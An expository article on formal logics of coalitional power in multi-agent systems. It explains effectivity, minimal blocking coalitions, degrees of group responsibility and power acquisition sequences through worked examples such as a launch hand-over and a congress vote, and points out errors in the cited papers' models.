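# How coalitions in multi-agent systems can acquire the power to block an outcome

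## Agents, states, joint actions and outcomes

A multi-agent system is a set of agents (people, firms, robots, programs) whose actions together determine what happens next. A coalition is any subset of those agents, whether or not they have agreed to act together. A coalition can block an outcome if its members can act in a way that prevents it, no matter what everyone else does. A coalition that cannot block an outcome now may be able to do so after the system changes, for instance after an agent who decides alone today hands the decision to the coalition. Logicians, computer scientists and game theorists have built models that define a coalition's power exactly and make it possible to count the steps a coalition would need to gain a power it lacks.

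Suppose agent a controls a launch that agents b and c would like to be able to stop. At the start, b and c cannot stop it. But a can transfer control to them by taking two actions, after which they can block the launch by both refusing it. How much power b and c have at the start, if any, depends on what "power" means, and defining it requires a model of who can do what, and when.

### The model

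The usual model has five parts. The first three are a finite set of agents, N, a set of states, Q, and a set of actions, Act. A state is a snapshot of the whole system, including whatever about its past still matters. A function d lists the actions open to each agent in each state, since these may change as the system moves. When the system is in state q and the k agents choose actions α₁ to αₖ, a transition rule o gives the next state, o(q, α₁, …, αₖ). Bulling and Dastani, in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, write the model as M = (N, Q, Act, d, o) and call it a concurrent game structure. A plainer name is "multi-agent transition system". Yazdanpanah and Dastani (2018), in *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility (Extended Abstract)*, also use this model when they measure how far a coalition is from being able to block something.

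A coalition's joint action consists of one action for each member. All agents choose at the same time, so none of them sees another's choice before making its own. A full joint action covers every agent in the system and determines the next state. A smaller coalition's joint action usually only narrows down the possible next states, because the result also depends on what the other agents do.

An outcome S is a set of states, and it occurs when the system enters one of them. Defining an outcome as a set lets the modeller group all the ways the same thing can happen, such as a launch in the morning or at night, and ignore differences that do not matter.

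The launch case fits into four states. Any agent without a real choice in a state has a single action there, "wait".

| State | Who has a choice | What leads where |
|---|---|---|
| q0: a holds the control | a | launch → qL; hold → q0; start the transfer → q1 |
| q1: the transfer is half done | a | launch → qL; hold → q1; complete the transfer → q2 |
| q2: b and c hold the control | b and c | at least one approves → qL; both refuse → q2 |
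| qL: the launch has happened | nobody | the system stays in qL |

The outcome S is the launch, so S = {qL}. In q2, one approval is enough for a launch, so stopping it takes two refusals. Until the transfer is complete, a can still change course and launch.

The model has some assumptions built in. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, single out three of them as too strong for many real situations:

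- Every coalition always has some joint action available. Games that end are the obvious trouble, since after the last move of rock-paper-scissors there is nothing left to do. The launch example gets round this by letting everyone wait forever in qL. Bulling and Dastani allow dead ends, but only complete ones: if one full joint action leads nowhere from a state, then none leads anywhere.
- What one agent can do does not depend on what another agent does at the same moment. Chen and Ju (2025), in *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics*, illustrate the failure with a room that has two people and one chair. Either person can sit down, but they cannot both do it.
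- Each full joint action has exactly one result. Their counterexample, which comes from Sergot's work on agency, is a vase on a table. If someone tips the table the vase might fall, and if it falls it might break.

A launch order that sometimes fails would also break the third assumption. Adding chance as an extra agent whose moves nobody controls restores the assumption, but a coalition then counts as able to guarantee something only if it can do so even with the worst possible luck.

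### Enforcing and avoiding

A coalition C can enforce an outcome in state q if it has a joint action after which the next state lies in that outcome whatever the remaining agents do. Game theorists call this alpha-effectivity. The same joint action has to work against every possible reply from the remaining agents.

In q0, agent a can enforce the launch (by launching) and can also enforce its absence from the next state (by holding). Bulling and Dastani say that a "controls" the outcome in such a case. Agents b and c, who can only wait in q0, can enforce neither. In q2, agent b can enforce the launch alone, by approving, but can enforce its absence only together with c, who might otherwise approve. "Enforce" refers only to the next step. If b and c refuse once, they keep the system out of qL for one step and will have to refuse again. Preventing an outcome permanently requires strategies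 over many steps.

There is a weaker notion with the quantifiers the other way round. C can avoid S in q if, for every joint action of the other agents, C has some reply that takes the system to a state outside S. The reply may differ from case to case. This is beta-effectivity (strictly, beta-effectivity for the states outside S). In symbols, where o(q, α, β) is the state that follows when C plays α and the others play β:

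- C can enforce the absence of S: there is an α such that, for all β, o(q, α, β) is not in S.
- C can avoid S: for all β, there is an α such that o(q, α, β) is not in S.

The first implies the second, since a joint action that works against every β also works against each β taken separately. The reverse does not hold. For example, two players each put a coin on the table at the same moment, heads or tails up, and S is "the coins match". Either player can avoid S, because for each choice the other might make, the opposite choice prevents a match. But neither player can enforce the absence of S, because whichever side a player settles on, the other may show the same side. Only the two players together can make sure that the coins differ.

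"Can avoid" is therefore weaker than it sounds. C can avoid S exactly when the other agents cannot enforce S, meaning that they have no joint action that leads to S whatever C does. Each coin player can avoid a match only in the sense that the opponent has no action that guarantees one. In the launch example, b cannot avoid the launch in q2, because c alone can enforce it.

Bulling and Dastani define blocking power in terms of enforcement rather than avoidance, because a player can use the ability to avoid an outcome only if they know the other side's move before choosing, and in this model nobody does. In real life people often do see the other side move first, and the model can represent this by adding states, without changing the definition. Suppose the first player shows a coin openly and the second player then answers. There is now one state in which heads is on the table and another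 in which tails is, and in each of them the second player can enforce a mismatch. The second player, who before could only avoid a match, can now prevent one, purely because the system has moved to another state. The launch example works in the same way.

Under this definition, adding members to a coalition never removes its ability to enforce an outcome, because the original members can play the same joint action as before, and it works whatever the new members do. Two coalitions with no common member also cannot enforce contradictory outcomes from the same state. If they could, both could act at once, and the next state would have to lie both inside and outside S.

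Enforcement also requires a guarantee, not just good odds. A coin player who tosses the coin instead of choosing a face will avoid a match half the time, but this does not count as enforcing a mismatch. A coalition with blocking power in this sense may never block anything, because enforcement does not depend on whether the agents know about their joint action, want to take it or have any right to. Li and Ju state explicitly that an action may be available to a coalition that does not know of it or would break the law by performing it.

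A list of what each coalition can enforce also omits what an action leaves for others to decide. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames*, give the example of two AI-driven robots at a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision, while robot b can only say "open" or "close", which matters only if a delegates. Both send their input at the same time. If the delegation is broken, so that the gate simply closes whenever a delegates, every coalition can still enforce exactly what it could before. Robot a can have the gate open or closed, and b can guarantee nothing. But a can no longer leave the decision to b. Chen and colleagues therefore also record a coalition's "actual powers", the exact set of results that each of its actions leaves possible. The omission matters less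 in the launch example, because the transfer there takes the system to a new state, and what b and c have gained appears as something they can enforce in q2. If a delegated and b answered within a single move, as at the gate, the gain would not appear at all.

### Where the models come from

The idea of describing power by what a group can guarantee comes from the study of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) traces it to Moulin and Peleg, who introduced effectivity functions in 1982 to analyse committees. An effectivity function gives, for each group, the sets of outcomes that the group can force the result to fall within. The encyclopedia's example is the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. The six founding states had 17 votes in total, and an act that the Commission had proposed needed 12. No state could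 block adoption alone, but France and Germany could together, since the other four had only nine votes.

A committee like this votes once, under fixed rules. Pauly's *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) puts a separate game at every state, and playing it leads to a new state with its own game. This makes it possible to study how coalitions acquire power, because different coalitions may be powerful in different states, and actions lead from one state to another. Pauly built coalition logic on these models. Its formula [C]φ is true in a state if coalition C can enforce that φ holds in the next state. Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) gives a fuller account. In the same year, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), from which Bulling and Dastani take the concurrent game structure. Chen and Ju describe ATL as coalition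 logic extended in time, since its formulas can express that a coalition can bring something about eventually or maintain it forever.

Papers about blocking power mostly call it "responsibility". Bulling and Dastani say that a coalition is "responsible" for an outcome if it can prevent that outcome, and they cite the saying that great power brings great responsibility. The reasoning is that if a coalition could have stopped something, it can only happen because the coalition let it. Two parties with a joint majority in parliament are in this sense responsible for a law, since they could vote it down. Bulling and Dastani stress that this holds even if nobody has a duty to prevent the outcome and even if the outcome never occurs. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, still express group responsibility in terms of strategic power, to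 which they add probability, time and knowledge.

"Responsible" is an unfortunate word here because it suggests blame, which is not intended. In an example from Bulling and Dastani, two drivers will crash if both of them drive. Either driver can prevent the crash by waiting, and a relative of the second driver can prevent it by poisoning that driver beforehand. All three have the power to prevent the crash, so under this definition a relative who poisons nobody is as responsible for it as the two drivers.

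## Which coalitions can block an outcome now

In 1982 the political scientist Nicholas Miller worked out a way to describe power without knowing what anyone wants. His later encyclopedia summary, *Power in Game Forms* (2007), starts from the game form, which is a game without the players' preferences. It specifies what each player can do and which result follows. Voting rules and constitutions are examples, since they fix how votes become decisions but not how anyone will vote. The games Pauly attached to the states of a system are, strictly speaking, also game forms, so Miller's distinctions apply separately to each state of a multi-agent transition system.

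Miller rearranges the table into two dimensions to show what a coalition can do. Each row is a joint action of the coalition, and each column is a joint action of everyone else. If some row does not contain outcome x, the coalition can rule x out by choosing that row, and it has preclusive power. If some row contains only x, the coalition can bring x about by choosing that row, and it has affirmative power. Suppose three people must pick one of three sites for a factory, and one of them may rule out one site before the other two choose. That person can block any one site but cannot decide where the factory goes.

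When only two outcomes are possible, a coalition that can block one can enforce the other. For example, a coalition that can block a launch can enforce "no launch", but it may still be unable to bring about a launch. Bulling and Dastani say that a coalition controls an outcome only if it can both block and enforce it. Miller uses "veto power" for a coalition's ability to secure one particular outcome, usually the status quo.

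A coalition cannot enforce an outcome that the remaining players can block, so their preclusive power limits its affirmative power. But a coalition may be unable to enforce an outcome even when the remaining players cannot block it. In the coin game, for example, neither player can enforce a match, and neither can block one. Miller calls power relations "determinate" if a coalition can enforce any outcome that the remaining players cannot block. A vote with a fixed quota and no abstentions is determinate, since a group can defeat a bill exactly when the remaining voters are too few to pass it.

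### Smallest and minimal blocking coalitions

A coalition that can block an outcome can still block it after gaining members, so a full list of blocking coalitions is mostly redundant. Bulling and Dastani narrow the list in two ways. They call a coalition "responsible" for S if it can block S and every other coalition that can block S contains it. At most one coalition can meet this definition, because two would have to contain each other. Often none does, so they also call a coalition "weakly responsible" if it can block S but no smaller coalition inside it can. There may be several of these minimal blocking coalitions.

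With finitely many agents, every blocking coalition contains a minimal one, since one can remove unneeded members until every remaining member is needed to block. The minimal coalitions therefore determine all the others. If there is only one minimal coalition, every blocking coalition contains it, so it is the smallest.

In the launch example the minimal coalitions are as follows.

| State | Minimal coalitions that can block the launch | Minimal coalitions that can force it |
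|---|---|---|
| q0: a holds the control | {a} | {a} |
| q1: the transfer is half done | {a} | {a} |
| q2: b and c hold the control | {b, c} | {b} and {c} |
| qL: the launch has happened | none | the empty coalition |

In q0 and q1, a can both force and block the launch, and so controls it. In q2, only b and c together control it. The transfer gives each of them a's full affirmative power to force the launch, but they can use a's preclusive power to block it only by acting together.

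The two drivers and the relative from the earlier example are in the opposite position, because forcing a crash takes all three of them, while any one can block it. The minimal blocking coalitions are {driver 1}, {driver 2} and {relative}, so there is no unique smallest one. The strict definition therefore doesn't single out any of the three, but Bulling and Dastani warn against concluding that nobody is responsible.

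Blocking coalitions therefore need not share any members, but any two coalitions that control the same outcome must share at least one, because otherwise they could enforce contradictory outcomes.

All of this applies to one state at a time. An investigator may know that the launch happened but not from which state. For such cases, Bulling and Dastani propose a cautious rule that a coalition should be named only if it qualifies in every state from which the outcome could have come about. Under this rule, no coalition can be named here, because a qualifies in q0 and q1 but b and c qualify in q2.

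### A vote in a congress

Yazdanpanah and Dastani's *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a congress with five Democrats (D), three Republicans (R) and two Greens (G). Each party votes as a bloc, nobody abstains, and a bill needs six votes to pass, so five votes against will block it. D can block alone. R and G can block only together, because the other parties would still have seven votes without R and eight without G. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore {D} and {R, G}.

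Neither coalition can pass the bill, because each has five votes and passage requires six, so each has only a veto. This fits Miller's general result that if two coalitions with no common member both have affirmative power, they can only secure the same single outcome, which here is the bill's defeat. D needs one of the other parties as a partner to control whether the bill passes.

The list changes if the outcome to be blocked is the bill's defeat, because blocking defeat means passing the bill. The minimal coalitions for that are {D, R} and {D, G}. The list also changes if a party splits. If two Republicans leave to found a new party, T, then R has one vote left, and R, G and T are all needed to block the bill, which R and G could do together before. D's position stays the same.

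The formal model that Yazdanpanah and Dastani print for this vote does not give the result they draw from it. The model has ten individual voters, and it enforces party unity by returning the system to the start whenever members of one party vote differently. But the bill has not passed at the start, so a split party blocks it just as a defeat would. Two Republicans can therefore block the bill by voting differently from each other, whatever anyone else does, and so can two Greens. One Republican and one Green can block it by both voting no, because either both parties are united against it, which leaves at most five of the ten votes in favour, or at least one party has split. A single Democrat can block it by voting no, for the same reason.

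The printed model therefore has fifteen minimal blocking coalitions, which are the five individual Democrats and the ten possible pairs of the other five members. The Democrats as a party and the Republicans with the Greens are not minimal, because both groups have far more members than they need to block the bill. Treating each party as one player with a weighted vote repairs the model and gives {D} and {R, G}, but it also removes the head count on which the paper bases its figures for each party's share. Keeping ten voters and letting them vote as they like would not give the intended answer, because any five members could then block the bill, which makes 252 minimal coalitions.

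Minimality can also mislead when some votes are already known, because a coalition can stop being a minimal blocking coalition when blocking becomes easier, not only when it loses power. Bulling and Dastani account for known votes by deleting everything that conflicts with them from the model. If a coalition was a minimal blocking coalition before the deletion but is not one afterwards, they say that it "can be held responsible", meaning that it acted incautiously. This works if the Greens have voted yes, because their vote is the reason R and G can no longer block the bill. But if the Republicans have voted no instead, G can block the bill alone, so {R, G} is no longer minimal. The definition then implies that R and G can be held responsible, although R did all it could and G has not yet voted.

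### Members whom nobody can replace

When there are several minimal blocking coalitions, some agents may matter more than others. Bulling and Dastani examine this with four players, each of whom can be pictured as having a button. The players block outcome S if player 2 presses and either player 4 presses or players 1 and 3 both press. The minimal blocking coalitions are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4}.

The paper lists these same coalitions, but its printed rule is slightly different and allows a third coalition. Under that rule, players 2 and 4 avert S by both leaving their buttons alone, so players 1, 3 and 4 can block S without player 2. If players 1 and 3 press and player 4 does not, either choice by player 2 completes one of the two patterns that avert S. The version above has players 2 and 4 press instead, which removes the extra coalition and leaves the paper's reasoning intact.

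Bulling and Dastani take some members out of a minimal blocking coalition and ask who could fill the gap. The removed group is "crucial" if every way of filling the gap that yields a minimal blocking coalition brings the whole group back. Formally, for a minimal blocking coalition C and a group Ĉ inside it, Ĉ is crucial in C if

for every coalition C′: if (C \ Ĉ) ∪ C′ is a minimal blocking coalition, then Ĉ ⊆ C′.

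If players 1 and 3 leave {1, 2, 3}, player 4 can replace them, so {1, 3} is not crucial. If only player 1 leaves, adding player 4 gives {2, 3, 4}, which can block S but is not minimal, because player 3 is superfluous. Only player 1 can restore a minimal coalition, so {1} is crucial, and so is {3} by the same argument. Two groups can therefore each be crucial even when their union is not.

This is a strange result if "crucial" is supposed to mean "irreplaceable", since player 4 could obviously step in for player 1. The stronger notion of a "necessary" group removes the oddity. The group formed by filling the gap now only has to be able to block, and need not be minimal:

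for every coalition C′: if (C \ Ĉ) ∪ C′ can block S, then Ĉ ⊆ C′.

Player 1 fails this test because {2, 3, 4} can block S. Player 2 passes it because nobody can avert S unless player 2 presses. Apart from the empty group, {2} is the only necessary group in the example.

Unlike crucial groups, necessary groups can be merged and remain necessary. So there is always a largest one, which Bulling and Dastani call the "most responsible" coalition. They prove that it consists of exactly those agents who belong to every minimal blocking coalition. The argument runs in two directions:

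- Suppose Ĉ is necessary in C, and let C′ be any other minimal blocking coalition. Take Ĉ out of C and add C′. The result can block S, because it contains C′. Since Ĉ is necessary, C′ must contain Ĉ. Hence a necessary group lies inside every minimal blocking coalition.
- Suppose an agent belongs to every minimal blocking coalition. Every blocking coalition contains a minimal one, so this agent belongs to every blocking coalition whatsoever. No replacement that leaves the agent out can work.

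One can therefore find the most responsible coalition without listing the minimal coalitions. As long as all agents together can block S, an agent belongs to the most responsible coalition if the others could not block S without that agent. In the launch example, this coalition consists of a in q0 and q1, and of b and c in q2. In the example with the two drivers, it is empty, because any two of the three people can still block the outcome.

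No party is indispensable for blocking the passage of the congress bill either, since the minimal blocking coalitions {D} and {R, G} have no common member. Bulling and Dastani colloquially call the drivers and the relative "equally responsible", which is reasonable because their positions are alike. That description would be wrong for the congress, where D can block alone but R and G need each other. An empty overlap shows only that nobody is indispensable, and comparing how much the parties count requires a power index. If the outcome to be blocked is instead the bill's defeat, D is indispensable because it belongs to both minimal coalitions.

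Later work also requires coalitions to be minimal, but considers a whole course of events instead of only the next step. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) look for minimal coalitions with a strategy that avoids an event throughout a game. In one of their games, the event to avoid is two coins showing different sides. Player 1 first picks one of two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose a side without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, one coin lands at random, and player 3 sees the result before setting the other. Player 3 cannot guarantee a match alone, because player 1 may pick mode A. The minimal coalitions are {1, 3}, in which player 1 picks mode B and player 3 copies the toss, and {2, 3}, whose members can agree on a side in advance. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus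 Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance use a minimal coalition that can force a statement about the whole future to come true, and they too note that there may be more than one.

### When nobody can block, and when nobody needs to

After the launch, even all three agents together cannot keep the next state out of S, so the list of minimal blocking coalitions is empty.

Chance can have the same effect. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and collide unless at least one stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it fails with probability 0.6. Even if both brake, they crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so no coalition can block a crash in the strict sense.

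The logic that Mu and Najib build on can also express a weaker condition, that a coalition can keep the probability of a crash below a given limit whatever the others do. Which coalitions can block the crash then depends on how much risk the modeller accepts. With a limit of 25 per cent, car 1 alone is the minimal coalition, because the risk is at most 20 per cent if it brakes, whereas car 2 braking alone leaves a risk of 60 per cent. Both cars have to brake to meet a limit of 15 per cent, and no coalition can meet a limit of 10 per cent.

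In the reverse case, the outcome S cannot happen in the next step. The next state will lie outside S whatever the agents do, so even the empty coalition, which has no members, satisfies the definition of being able to block S. The empty coalition is also the smallest blocking coalition and the only minimal one, because every other coalition contains it and so has members it doesn't need to block S.

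Whether an agent counts as a minimal blocker can depend on how finely the modeller divides time into steps. Suppose the launcher in the launch example begins in a locked state, and agent a has to unlock it to reach q0. No action in the locked state leads to a launch in one step, so {a} is not a minimal blocking coalition there, even though a alone decides whether a launch will ever become possible. If the modeller merged unlocking and launching into a single action, {a} would again be a minimal blocking coalition.

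Yazdanpanah and Dastani, in *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility*, call this case the "responsibility paradox". Every group contains the empty group, so every group counts as fully responsible for something that cannot happen. Yazdanpanah and Dastani conclude that their measure of a group's share in blocking power does not apply here, and its formula would require dividing zero by zero. The case also arises in their extended version of the congress vote, where passing the bill only allows a president to start a war. No vote leads to war in the next step, so by the definition the minimal blocking coalition at the start is the empty one, although they state that it is {D} or {R, G}.

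## Sequences that lead to blocking power, and the length of the shortest one

At the start of the launch example, the only minimal blocking coalition is {a}. A list of minimal blocking coalitions therefore does not distinguish b from {b, c}, even though b and c together will be able to block the launch if a hands over control, while b alone will never be able to. Yazdanpanah and Dastani distinguish such groups by counting the steps from the present state to the nearest state in which the group would be a minimal blocking coalition.

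### From sequences to a degree

Their basic notion is the power acquisition sequence. Take a coalition C, an outcome S and a present state q. A series of full joint actions ᾱ₁, …, ᾱₙ is a power acquisition sequence for C if there are states r₁, …, rₙ₊₁ such that:

- r₁ is the present state q;
- each joint action leads to the next state, so that o(rᵢ, ᾱᵢ) = rᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n;
- C is a minimal blocking coalition for S in the last state, rₙ₊₁.

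The length n of the sequence is the number of joint actions in it. A coalition that is already a minimal blocking coalition needs no actions, so its shortest sequence has length 0.

The acquisition distance, ℓ, is the length of the shortest power acquisition sequence. Yazdanpanah and Dastani turn it into a score between 0 and 1, which they call the functional degree of responsibility:

functional degree of C in q = 1 / (ℓ + 1), or 0 if C has no power acquisition sequence.

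(Their structural degree measures something else, namely how large a part of a present blocking coalition a group makes up.)

In q0, the shortest sequence for {b, c} has two joint actions. Agent a starts the transfer while b and c wait, and then a completes it while they wait again. The distance is therefore 2, and the degree is 1/3. The table lists the degrees of three coalitions in every state of the example.

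| State | Distance for {b, c} | Degree of {b, c} | Degree of {a} | Degree of {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0: a holds the control | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| q1: the transfer is half done | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| q2: b and c hold the control | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| qL: the launch has happened | no sequence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent a's score drops from 1 to 0 when it completes the transfer, because it cannot get the control back. The three agents together can block the launch in every state but the last, but they score 0 throughout because they always have at least one member too many to be a minimal blocking coalition.

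Yazdanpanah and Dastani borrow the idea of counting steps from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's 2004 measure of causal responsibility, which applies to past events. Suppose a bill that needs six votes passes with eight. Two of the other yes votes would have to change before any single yes vote became decisive, so each yes vote is responsible for the result to degree 1/(2 + 1), or 1/3. The functional degree counts future joint actions instead of changed votes.

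The exact degrees mean little, because any other formula that falls as the distance grows would rank coalitions in the same order. Under this formula, a coalition one step away from blocking power has half the degree of one that already has it, while the difference between nine steps and ten is less than 0.01. A degree of 1/2 does not mean that a coalition has an even chance of getting the power.

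### Finding the shortest sequence

Computing the degree is a shortest-path problem. It is easiest to work backwards from the states in which C has the power, since this gives the distance from every state at once:

1. Mark every state in which C is a minimal blocking coalition. To test a state, check whether C can block S there. Then repeat the check for C without its first member, without its second member, and so on. C passes if it can block and none of the reduced coalitions can.
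2. Give the marked states distance 0.
3. Give distance 1 to every other state from which some full joint action leads to a marked state.
4. Give distance 2 to every state still without a number from which some full joint action leads to a state at distance 1. Continue in this way until a round adds no new states.
5. C has no power acquisition sequence from any state that is still without a number, so its degree there is 0.

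The first step only needs to test C with one member removed at a time, because adding members to a group never takes away its blocking power. If any smaller group inside C could block, so could some group containing all but one of C's members.

For {b, c} in the launch example, the search marks q2, then gives q1 distance 1 and q0 distance 2. It never reaches qL, because no transition leads from qL to another state.

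This is a breadth-first search. It examines each transition at most once, so it is fast if the model is already written out in full. Writing out the model takes the most computation, because each added agent multiplies the number of full joint actions. Ten members of a congress who can each vote yes or no have 1,024 full joint actions in a single vote.

### Why the degree rises at every step of a shortest sequence

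A coalition C may have many power acquisition sequences. In the launch example, {b, c} has infinitely many, because agent a can hold any number of times before starting the transfer. Yazdanpanah and Dastani prove that C's degree rises at every step of a sequence exactly when the sequence is a shortest one.

The proof relies on the fact that one step can reduce the distance by at most 1. Suppose a joint action leads from state r to state r′, and C is at distance m in r′. Putting that joint action before a shortest sequence from r′ gives a sequence of length m + 1 from r, so the distance in r is at most m + 1.

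Now take a power acquisition sequence with n steps. The distance in its last state is 0.

- Suppose the degree rises at every step. Then the distance falls at every step, and since it cannot fall by more than 1, it falls by exactly 1. After n steps it is 0, so it was n at the start. No sequence from the start is shorter than n, and this one is a shortest sequence.
- Suppose the sequence is a shortest one. Then the distance is n at the start, and it has n steps in which to reach 0. Since no step can reduce it by more than 1, every step must reduce it by exactly 1, and the degree rises each time.

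If a holds once before starting the transfer, the sequence has three steps, and the degrees of {b, c} along it are 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The hold is a wasted step, so it leaves the degree at 1/3.

It also follows that if C has a degree of 1/k in a state, there are at least k − 1 other states in which C has a higher degree, including one in which C is a minimal blocking coalition. For example, {b, c} has a degree of 1/3 in q0, and the two states in which it has a higher degree are q1 and q2.

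### The congress and the president

Yazdanpanah and Dastani illustrate the functional degree with their extended version of the congress vote, in which the Democrats (D), Republicans (R) and Greens (G) decide whether the president may start a war. Three of the eight possible combinations of votes lead to approval: all parties in favour, only D and R in favour, and only D and G in favour. If congress approves, the president (P) decides whether to start the war; otherwise there is no war. The outcome S consists of the states in which war has begun.

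The paper assigns a degree of 1 to D and to {R, G}, because each can vote the bill down. It assigns 1/2 to the president, who has no say at first but can veto the war after one joint action, an approving vote in congress. Groups that combine the president with any of the parties get 0, since the president never needs their help to veto. The paper also lists D among the groups with degree 0, a few lines after giving it a degree of 1. This contradiction is probably a slip, and Yazdanpanah and Dastani repeat it in the shorter version.

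Even without the slip, the ranking would not follow from the definition, though it looks sensible. Since no vote in congress leads straight to war, the only minimal blocking coalition at the start is the empty one, and its degree is 1. D and {R, G} are not minimal at that point, because war cannot happen yet and no members are needed to block it. They do not become minimal blocking coalitions later. Once congress has approved the bill, only the president can stop the war, and once congress has rejected it, there is no war left to stop. D and {R, G} therefore have degree 0, so the stray 0 for D is correct under the definition. The president's 1/2 is also correct.

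A natural repair is to count a coalition as blocking war if it can guarantee that war never happens, however many steps that takes. D and {R, G} then have a degree of 1, as the paper intends, because each can vote no. But the president can also guarantee this from the start, by planning to veto the war if congress approves it. The president therefore already has the power to block war, so the president's distance is 0 and the degree is 1. Yazdanpanah and Dastani come close to saying this when they remark that "convincing the president is also adequate" for avoiding the war.

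The paper's figures follow if S contains both the states in which congress has approved the war and those in which war has begun. D and {R, G} can then block S at the start, but the president cannot. After an approval, the president can make sure that the next state lies outside S. The table compares the three readings, treating each party as one player and assuming that a rejected bill stays rejected.

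| Coalition | Degree in the paper | Blocking war in the next state | Blocking war for good | Blocking approval or war in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {P} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {D} | 1, and also 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {R, G} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {P, D} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the empty coalition | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(The empty coalition scores 1/2 in the last two columns because a rejection in congress leads to a state in which nobody needs to do anything to prevent war.)

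The last column matches the paper for every coalition that has members, but this reading describes the president's power strangely. It treats the outcome as having occurred as soon as congress approves, even though the president can still stop the war. The president therefore gains the power to block the outcome only after it has occurred, and can then end it but not prevent it.

The definition permits this because it does not forbid a power acquisition sequence from passing through S or ending there. Suppose agent a launches, and the public outcry forces a to give b and c control over all later launches. The first launch would then be a step in a power acquisition sequence for b and c. That is reasonable if what matters is the next launch, but if a single launch is the disaster, the search should exclude every state in S.

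### Why the launch example works

The launch example avoids these difficulties because some agent can launch at once in every state: a in q0 and q1, and either b or c in q2. The empty coalition cannot block the launch in any state, even for one step. The president's problem does not arise for b and c either. In q0 and q1 they cannot guarantee that the launch will never happen, since a could launch before handing over control. In q2 they can guarantee this by refusing every time. Their degrees are 1/3, 1/2 and 1 whether blocking means preventing the launch for one step or permanently.

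The problem returns if we change the model slightly so that the launcher begins in a locked state, as in the earlier variant. Agent a's degree in that state is 1/2, although a can prevent a launch forever by never unlocking the launcher, which puts a in the same position as the president. The degree of {b, c} in the locked state is 1/4 on either reading, because unlocking adds a third step to their shortest sequence.

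It also matters that a cannot revoke the transfer. If a could revoke it while b and c were refusing, the pair would still be a minimal blocking coalition in q2, because their refusals prevent a launch in the next state. But a could return the system to q0 by revoking the transfer, then launch from there. The functional degree of {b, c} in q0 would still be 1/3, even though their blocking power might last only one step.

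### What the degree says about where to invest

Yazdanpanah and Dastani motivate their measure with the example of a campaign that wants to prevent a war and has limited resources. They argue that the campaign has reason to invest in the president even before congress votes, because the president may later have the power to stop the war. Investing in a group that can never acquire that power would achieve nothing.

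This is a good reason to look beyond the present state, but it does not always support ranking groups by their distance. It does in the launch example, because persuading a in q0 prevents the launch, whereas persuading b and c helps only if a hands over control first. In the war example, a firm promise from the president prevents the war as surely as one from D, so the campaign should approach whichever is easier to persuade.

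The president may even be the better choice, because the campaign can wait for the vote and approach the president only if congress approves. If each party's vote were a coin toss, the probability of approval would be 3/8. If persuading D and persuading the president cost the same, relying on the president would then cost the campaign 3/8 as much on average, even though the president's degree is half that of D. However, the president might ask for more after the vote, because nobody else could still stop the war.

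#### Groups with members to spare

Minimality has a similar justification: a campaign should not pay people whose help it does not need. But the functional degree applies minimality too strictly, because it gives a group with one superfluous member the same score as a powerless group.

Another example in the paper is an operation involving a surgeon, an assistant and an anaesthetist. The patient dies if the anaesthetist refuses to work, or if the surgeon and the assistant both refuse. The minimal coalitions that can prevent the death are the anaesthetist with the surgeon and the anaesthetist with the assistant, and each pair has a degree of 1. Yazdanpanah and Dastani point out that all three together have a degree of 0. The surgeon alone also has a degree of 0, even though the full team can save the patient and the surgeon can't if the anaesthetist refuses. The degree would therefore mislead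 someone who wants to know which groups can prevent a death rather than which to pay.

Because of minimality, a power acquisition sequence can also end with a coalition no better off than it was. Suppose b alone controls the launch and then gives c the power to launch as well, so that preventing a launch now requires both to refuse. Before the change, b and c together could already block the launch because b could, but c was superfluous, so the pair's distance was 1 and its degree 1/2. After the change both are necessary, so the pair's degree rises to 1, even though blocking has become harder and the pair has gained nothing.

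One could drop minimality and measure the distance to the nearest state in which a coalition can block S, even if it has more members than it needs. Yazdanpanah and Dastani's 2018 extended abstract could be read this way, because it describes a responsible group only as one that can preclude the outcome, though it refers to Bulling and Dastani for the formal details. The surgical team would then have a degree of 1, and adding members to a coalition could never lower its degree. In the war example, however, every coalition can block war for one step at the start, so every coalition would have a degree of 1. Dropping minimality therefore helps only if blocking also means more than preventing S in the next step.

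#### Costs, chances and the number of routes

Each joint action counts as one step, however difficult it is and however many people must cooperate. Signing a form and amending a constitution both add 1 to the distance. The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides time. If a could transfer control in a single action, the degree of {b, c} in q0 would be 1/2 instead of 1/3, even if a were no more willing to do it.

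The degree also does not depend on how likely a sequence is or how many sequences there are. The president's degree would be 1/2 whether Congress was almost certain to approve the war or almost certain to reject it. If approval required all three parties to vote in favour, only one of the eight voting patterns would let the president decide, instead of three. If each party voted by coin toss, the probability of such a pattern would fall from 3/8 to 1/8, but the president's degree would stay the same.

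Critics have raised the same objection to the causal measure on which the functional degree is modelled. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that the measure counts how many further changes are needed to reverse an effect, but not how many minimal sets of such changes exist. In the vote that passed with eight votes, any two of the other seven yes votes form such a set, so there are 21 sets. The degree would be the same if there were only one set of two.

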